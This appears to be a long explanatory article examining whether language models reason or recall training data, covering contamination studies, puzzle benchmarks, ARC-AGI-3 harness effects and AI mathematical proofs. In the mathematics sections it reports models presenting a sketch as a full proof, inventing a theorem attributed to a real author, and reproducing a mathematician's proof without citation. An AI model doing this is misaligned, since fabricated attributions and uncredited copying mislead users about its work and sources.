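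Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the critics' assumption that each answer is like a weighted coin toss. They argue that someone who really understands a school maths question should get it right every time, whatever name it uses, so any variation between versions suggests a lack of understanding. This argument is fair when only the names change, but weaker when the numbers change, because people who understand addition still sometimes forget to carry a digit.

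The rewritten questions also differed in the size of their numbers. One original question was about 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in that question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, so they show that harder arithmetic could have lowered scores, but not how much of the total drop it caused.

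Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They gave each template its own level of difficulty in their analysis, because 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and allowing for this removed the effect in 4 of those 8 models.

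Długosz and colleagues then changed how the models had to answer. When Phi-2 wrote a short program and let the computer do the sums, the gap disappeared, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer when the format was unfamiliar. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, they could find no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. So the original diagnosis may be right for a few models, but not for all of them. The other 12 models may have small drops too, because 100 templates are too few to detect a small drop reliably. All the models were small and none was recent.

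The statistical objections don't apply to the questions with irrelevant clauses, on which even GPT-4o lost more than 30 points. The dispute there is over whether the clauses are really irrelevant. If a problem mentions that five kiwis were small, a pupil might reasonably suspect that the teacher wants them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a new experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its irrelevant-clause questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was truly irrelevant. On all 945 usable questions, scores fell about as much as in the original study. On the 117 whose clauses GPT-5.5 judged irrelevant, they fell by at most 2 points, which is within the range of chance.

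GPT-4o was tested in both studies and its drop vanished too, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation; the choice of clauses also mattered. But the filter was very strict, and may have removed the most tempting distractions along with the ambiguous ones. For example, it rejected "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which a careful reader would ignore. This is less of a worry because a second, more lenient judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero.

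Some mistakes in the original study can't be explained by ambiguous wording. In one question, Liam buys school supplies and has to work out what to pay *now*, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

The best models now have little trouble with school maths in English, but they may still struggle in other languages. The Quebec AI institute Mila describes MGSM-Pro, a nine-language version of a school maths test. Changing the digits in the questions lowered scores sharply in many of the languages with little training text.

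### Looking for leaks from outside

A drop in a model's score on new questions is indirect evidence of a leak. Searching the training data would be better, but most developers don't publish it, so outsiders look for traces in the model's behaviour. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three methods on six models with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

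A web search found both the wording and the answer online for 13.8% of 513 questions. Developers could have collected these questions for training, but the search doesn't show whether any did. In a second test, rewriting 100 questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them lowered the average score by 7 points. However, GPT-4o scored 9 points higher when the questions were only paraphrased, which suggests that the results are very noisy.

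The third method hides part of a question and asks the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar count 72.5% of the questions as contaminated this way, but many of these cases involve a single missing word, which a good reader could often guess from the rest of the sentence. Their other version hides one of the wrong options and tells the model which option is right. Reproducing the hidden option is better evidence of contamination because its exact wording usually can't be deduced, though some wrong options, such as the next number in a series, are easy to guess. The models reproduced the hidden option 14% of the time on average.

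Even a perfect detector of leaked test questions would not show how much the leak raised the score. To measure that, researchers have to put test questions into a model's training data on purpose.

### Leaking a test on purpose

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained dozens of small models from scratch. They mixed into the training text between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to about 10 copies, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies their scores rose sharply, and with enough copies some models solved nearly all of them.

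When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores of every model they report fell back to between 0% and 0.04%. The models had memorised solutions without learning any usable mathematics from them.

This is the clearest example of pure recall in the debate, but the conditions were extreme. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot. A hundred copies of the test made up about 2% of its training text, and about 20% of the smallest model's. The uncontaminated models couldn't solve competition problems at all, so they had no skill for the leaked solutions to improve. A model that can already do some algebra might learn more from the same text.

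Training on more new text also reduced the effect of leaked solutions. So did adding randomness to the choice of tokens, which made some heavily contaminated models up to 40 times worse. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution, and longer solutions give more chances for such an error.

In Zhang and Emami's experiment, a stronger reward for confidence improved accuracy only on the leaked questions. Across the full range of the reward, accuracy on those questions rose by about 21 points in the largest model and 10 in the smallest.

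Rewording a question doesn't always expose a memorised answer. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, created 2,048 programming tasks that nobody can solve by reasoning. Each has a missing value, four candidates and an arbitrary code, and only a private list shows which candidate belongs to which code. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on each half of the list, so each task's answer was in the training data of only one version. This rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were just easier.

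Without the leak, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. With it, they scored 3.2 to 10.7 points higher. Rewording the tasks left the gain almost unchanged, and changing the names and layout of the data still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. The models only had to connect a code with a value, and that connection didn't depend on the surrounding sentences. A MATH problem requires a whole solution, which is probably why rewording lowered scores much more there. So a model that does equally well on a paraphrased test may still have memorized the answers, especially if the questions ask for a single fact.

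### Questions with the same meaning

Developers usually remove test questions from their training data by searching for matching text, which misses rewritten questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call such a question a semantic duplicate. It has different wording, but anyone who learns to solve it can also solve the original. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination.

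Researchers searched for duplicates of test questions in all the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, one of the few capable models with public training data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, picked out the closest matches to each test question, and then used a language model to check whether each match was a real duplicate. Every question in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The standard filters together caught only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

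To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Exact duplicates and duplicates with the same structure in a new story produced hardly any difference in results. Accuracy on the related benchmark, TrueDetective, stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to new questions from the same test but not beyond it.

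The results on the other two tests are less clear. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on exact duplicates raised accuracy from 37% to 48% on the leaked half and to 43% on the other. Rewritten puzzles hardly helped, and one set lowered the score to 28%. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's original training data already contained about half of the test word for word, a mistake its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, a programming test, rewritten questions raised accuracy from 46% to 55% on the leaked half and 54% on the other. The improvement extended beyond MBPP, as the same questions raised the score on another programming test, HumanEval, by even more, from 55% to 67%.

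The flat TrueDetective score is weak evidence too. Olmo 3 scored close to the roughly 24% that guessing gives, so it could barely do the test to begin with. A model might improve at simple detective stories and still be unable to solve difficult ones.

Training on that many duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers also tried using fewer. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of a given test question. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the test, and trained three models on the result. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse during training.

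Calling this a natural dose is an exaggeration, because the rate comes from a programming test and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, so MuSR-style problems made up 5% of the training examples. But the result shows that a model can improve on questions that nobody leaked, so simply dividing questions into clean and contaminated is inadequate.

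It is debatable whether this counts as contamination. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the worked solutions for the main experiments, and Olmo 3 may have learned a better method for that kind of puzzle from them. A student who improves by working through old exams hasn't cheated, although the mark may reflect exam technique more than knowledge of the subject. Merely similar texts produced no comparable gains, so the model needed examples of the same kind of problem.

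### What a drop proves about the fade-out version

Models can solve some questions they haven't already seen, so the strictest form of the fade-out claim is false. Phi-2, a small, old model, had one of the larger drops on GSM1k but still kept about nine-tenths of its original score. If the new questions are as difficult as the old ones, a drop shows how much the old score exaggerated the model's ability, but it doesn't show that the remaining correct answers were recalled.

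The absence of a drop proves less when the new questions resemble old ones. GSM1k's writers produced new sentences about shares and shopping, but the underlying problems were of a kind common in textbooks and on websites. If Olmo 3's data are typical, a modern model has probably trained on close equivalents of many standard test questions. GPT-4o's nearly identical scores on the old and new tests show that it didn't depend on having seen those particular questions, but not how it would do on a kind of problem absent from its training data.

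A more moderate fade-out claim, that success declines gradually with distance from the training examples, is much harder to refute, and the MuSR results fit it fairly well. But unfamiliar questions are often harder too, and people also do worse on them. To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, a test would need familiar and unfamiliar problems that are equally hard for someone who has seen neither. GSM1k comes close to this, but only for unfamiliar problems very similar to the familiar ones, and on those the best models of 2024 showed almost no decline.

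## Puzzle tests: "The Illusion of Thinking" and ARC-AGI-3

Two tests use puzzles instead of school maths, so recalled answers should help less. Apple's test explains the rules of some classic puzzles and then makes the puzzles longer and longer. ARC-AGI-3 uses newly invented games and doesn't explain the rules. Early results on both were poor, and critics of each test said its format had caused some of the failures.

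### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps at length before they answer. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, compared DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Several members of the team had worked on GSM-Symbolic.

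In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In blocks world, the player has to restack lettered blocks in a given order.

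The researchers made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs or blocks, and ran each model 25 times at each size. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

On the smallest puzzles, models that answered directly did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size every model scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

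### Why 15 disks was too many

To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so T(n) = 2^n − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and fifteen take 32,767.

Apple asked for the complete list of moves. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, counts about 10 tokens per move, so the answer for 15 disks would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the limit. No model could have passed, however well it reasoned. The most disks that fit within the limit is 12, at about 41,000 tokens. Apple's revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

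Claude Opus wrote most of Lawsen's reply, and Lawsen later explained that it was meant as satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). Some of its objections are still sound, but the output limit can't explain the main result, because the models collapsed at seven or eight disks and the answer for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens.

Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models were cutting their answers short. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early would leave a correct, unfinished list, whereas in Apple's tests with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after only 40 or 50 moves.

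*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) avoided the limit by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns, and the pair often repeated cycles of legal moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that the performance of Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 also collapsed at around seven or eight disks.

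### Small errors in long answers

A sudden collapse doesn't necessarily mean that a model has stopped reasoning. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if the risk of an error is the same at every move, an extra disk roughly squares the chance of a perfect answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. At a constant error rate, even that score requires getting about 99.3% of individual moves right. At the same error rate, R1 would solve about 3% of puzzles with nine disks (0.182²) and 0.1% with ten. In 25 attempts that would look like a collapse, and R1 did collapse at nine disks.

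Shojaee and colleagues object that R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token. This rules out unlucky random choices as the main cause, but the most likely token can also be wrong, so errors could still build up. A better objection is that the error rate doesn't look constant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in accuracy. They argue that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop indicates pattern matching. But their paper gives the formula for a constant error rate, which predicts an abrupt drop on the Tower of Hanoi whatever process produces the moves. Apple's paper also has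 no human results for comparison, and many people would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

A different set-up can prevent the errors from building up. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split the 20-disk puzzle into single moves and completed more than a million of them without a mistake. People designed the way the system divided the work, so the result doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone.

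### Boats too small to cross the river

Lawsen's most damaging objection is that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, but puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with three seats. The simulator still marked models wrong for not solving them.

Shojaee and colleagues now use only river crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their finding still holds, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong around the fourth move, though it was almost perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suggest that the web has fewer examples of river crossing for models to learn from, which would support the fade-out version of the copying claim.

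The failure was limited to some puzzles, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran only solvable puzzles, ten times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the small ones that use a two-seat boat. It also reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. That puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and three seats, where there are very few solutions. Difficulty evidently depends on how hard it is to search for a solution as well as how long the solution is, and the effect of either could be confused with that of unfamiliarity.

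### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran too few trials to measure accuracy properly.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that Lawsen's test measures something else. They argue that programs for well-known puzzles are probably in the training data, and that a student who solves an integral with software hasn't shown they can do it by hand. They are right about the Tower of Hanoi, which is a standard programming exercise, so a model could pass the test by recall. But this also makes the models' original failure on the puzzle poor evidence for the fade-out claim, because they had very likely seen its method many times.

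Apple's own follow-up experiment also suggests that the models had difficulty carrying out the recursive method, since including it in the prompt didn't help them. Providing a method didn't help with checker jumping either, but that method was a search that tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends. Doing that by hand can take many more steps than the solution itself.

A cleaner test needs problems that no model can have seen. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) uses random logical formulas made of many terms. The model receives the first g terms and a set of examples, each a row of 0s and 1s with a label. The label depends on whether the number of terms true for that row is odd or even. To find the next term, the model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each label, cancel that contribution, and find which inputs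 determine the remainder. A larger g means more cancelling, but the last step stays equally hard.

Without tools, success collapsed as g grew, even for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, though it collapsed at smaller values of g for smaller models. It did not collapse when the models could write and run code. The models could not have recalled the answers because the formulas were random, so this is much better evidence than the Lua program.

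Apple's finding that language models become unreliable when they have to carry out a long series of exact steps in text still holds, though newer models get through more steps before this happens. Its larger conclusion about barriers to general reasoning has held up much less well. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro solves block-stacking problems even in disguised form. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the failures on long series of steps matter mainly when the model can't run code.

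### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tests are run by a foundation called ARC Prize. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that scores went from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, before a preview of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7%. OpenAI had trained that model on the test's public examples. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on unpublished tasks, to reduce the risk of leaks.

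ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games. A model receives a text version of each frame and the level number. It has to find out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions it uses compared with people.

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

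The first scores, in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

### A harness that discarded the model's reasoning

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but not the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the problem to the harness. After each action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest moves too. So the model had to work out the game again at every turn, with less and less of its history available.

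OpenAI changed two settings so that the harness kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's official score was 7.8%, so the public games seem to have been easier for it.

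Testers use a plain harness to treat every company's model alike. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder, would forbid a harness built for the benchmark but allow general settings available to all customers. He accepts that different settings for different companies may make comparisons less fair, but considers this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

### GPT-6 Astra and the adapter

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the unpublished games:

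| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning turned off than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With reasoning off, there should be little reasoning to preserve, so that gain may come mainly from how the adapter handles the history. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

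OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, with a footnote about the two changed settings. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. Constantin's headline overstates the harness's role, because Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with the same kind of help.

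Some of the failures behind the low scores came from deleting the model's experience of the game, though before July someone could reasonably have taken the scores as evidence that language models can't learn from experience within a game. Astra scored 99.9% with its memory managed in a particular way, so a customer who connects it to a cruder harness shouldn't expect the same performance.

The adapter makes the comparison with people more equal, because a human player remembers the plan behind the last move. But ARC Prize considers the Standard harness better for comparing models, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed on it without the adapter. It defines AGI as a system able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize now reports both scores in *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

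### ARC Prize's reading of the result

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in ability. In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models, even if models learned to finish the games. It was also struck by Astra's notes, in which the model recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In one entry, Astra recorded the player's coordinates and noted that the player was carrying nothing and facing west.

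These notes are evidence against the no-model version of the copying claim, but less direct evidence than the Othello experiments, because nobody altered the notes to see whether the next move would change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, welcomed them as the kind of symbolic world model he had long argued for. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but thought the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected many problems on open-ended work.

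ARC Prize is similarly cautious about the score, writing "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real tasks often lack. The games are new to the model, but they all share a format, and anyone can play the 25 public ones. OpenAI says in a footnote that the changed settings were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether the training included similar games. The result is therefore strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules in this kind of game, but weaker evidence that it can do so in other situations.

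Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapter for its perfect score. Some other recent models were far behind, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.1% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap is due to the models themselves.

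## Mathematical problems that had no published answer

A model can't copy an answer that nobody has written down. Unsolved problems are therefore a harder test of the claim that models copy their answers than reworded exam questions are, as long as the answer is missing from the literature. Even specialists can find that difficult to establish.

### Ten Erdős problems that were already solved

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom lists on a website as solved or open. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted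 his post. GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems, which Bloom had listed as open only because he didn't know about the papers.

Any such claim raises the separate questions of whether the result is correct, whether it is new, and where the idea came from. GPT-5's ten solutions were correct but not new. Finding them was still useful, and over the following months AI tools helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by searching the literature. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled an 80-year-old Erdős problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this time the company published supporting remarks from mathematicians, including Bloom.

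### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test models on problems that people had solved but not published. The eleven mathematicians took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, small steps toward a larger theorem. In February 2026 the mathematicians posted the questions with encrypted answers, and they released the key about a week later.

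In trials run by the mathematicians who set the ten questions, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think produced correct solutions to only two. One solution used a faster method than the one found by Tammy Kolda, who had set the question. Kolda then searched the web and found the main idea in an existing paper, which the model had not cited. For another question, Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of his proof on his home page, and ChatGPT quoted it as if it were a detailed proof.

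OpenAI tried the questions on an unreleased model. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company says it first thought six of the proofs were probably correct, then withdrew one after experts looked at it. Staff suggested strategies to retry and, for some problems, chose the best of several attempts. Harvard FAS reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems. But the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and couldn't always tell how much of the work people had done.

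For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, for up to 24 hours and without human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how 30 specialists refereed the anonymised solutions much as they would for a journal. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes a similar test in October, with proofs of up to 12 pages. These are the results of both rounds:

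| Round | System | Main model | Problems solved, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 |
| June | UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | (no added harness) | 5 |
| June | Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 |
| October | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | (no added harness) | 7 |
| October | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
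| October | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| October | Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil's score in June is debatable because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers kept it from submitting an answer to one problem, which the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) therefore gives the best result as "six or seven". First Proof (2026) later announced that ProofCouncil had improved by two problems in October, which is true only if the missing answer counts as correct.

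Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that solves 70% of such problems on average would score from 5 to 9 in most rounds. The organisers had tried the June problems on several other models beforehand and none had solved any, so these were not typical lemmas. But all the problems had short proofs, and many of the questions stated what to prove, whereas a researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true.

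The October round introduced negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Siege withheld five of its answers and was right on three of the five it submitted. The harness could help or hurt a lot. MerLean solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did on its own, while ProofCouncil solved more but cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Humanize, the only system built on a downloadable model, made major errors in every solution.

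### A correct proof with borrowed ideas

The referees in June had to pass any comprehensible, correct solution, however bad its citations. Richard Schwartz's problem shows why this matters. He had recently proved that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide if you want to make a Möbius band by giving it a half twist and joining the ends. That question had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof, he set a variant with a different kind of map from the strip into space, so that a system couldn't simply quote his theorem.

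Three of the four systems solved it, all by translating Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper immediately if a person had submitted it. The proof was correct and the theorem was new in a narrow sense, but the main idea was Schwartz's.

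Another problem was to determine whether a randomly disturbed heat equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. Three mathematicians had taken four to five weeks to solve it. ProofCouncil solved it by a different method and proved a stronger intermediate result than they had. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

On one geometry problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed by inventing a theorem nearly identical to the one it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, and deducing the answer from it. Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems did best on problems that resembled published results, and that they often worked through the routine steps in detail but skipped over the hardest ones.

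### How a fluid can blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids such as air and water. They treat the fluid as continuous rather than made of molecules, and apply Newton's second law at every point. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid as it moves along. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Friction tends to smooth out the motion, which makes this harder.

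The official problem can be settled by proving that flows always stay smooth when there is no outside force, or by finding a flow that blows up under a smooth force. The second option would be trivial if any force were allowed, because you could write down a motion that blows up and define the force f as whatever balances the equation. But f would normally blow up too, so the difficulty is to find a motion in which the other terms become enormous and cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

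OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) presents a fluid motion whose speed becomes infinite. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The central region shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations no longer describe a real fluid at that point.

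The result is proved, and OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians meant, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but that is far easier than checking the whole argument.

OpenAI began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. It gave all the open Millennium problems to groups of agents that could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, showing that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up with no outside force. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and used OpenAI's coding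 tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce the Lean version. An OpenAI researcher said the computing cost several million dollars.

### Buckmaster's objection and OpenAI's reply

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. They had worked on it privately for about a year with help from several language models. Buckmaster says they had put all their drafts into Codex.

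Buckmaster says OpenAI began its project only after hearing of their work. He knew of almost nobody else trying to solve the Navier–Stokes prize problem with a smooth force, and didn't think a model would choose that approach within a few days from the problem statement alone. He also says he asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer. He says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data, and he doesn't claim that it did.

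OpenAI acknowledges the rumour but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says it gave every version of the problem to different groups of agents, which would explain why some worked on the version with a force, and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. OpenAI thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. The pair's breakthrough came in mid-August, so if this is right, the most important drafts played no part.

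Both groups could have taken the basic approach from published work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already built blowups by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, but the force they needed was not smooth. Quanta Magazine quotes Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, as calling those two the heroes of the story. The agents could read the published literature, so a resemblance between the two projects is weak evidence of a leak, but outsiders can't rule one out because they can't inspect the training data.

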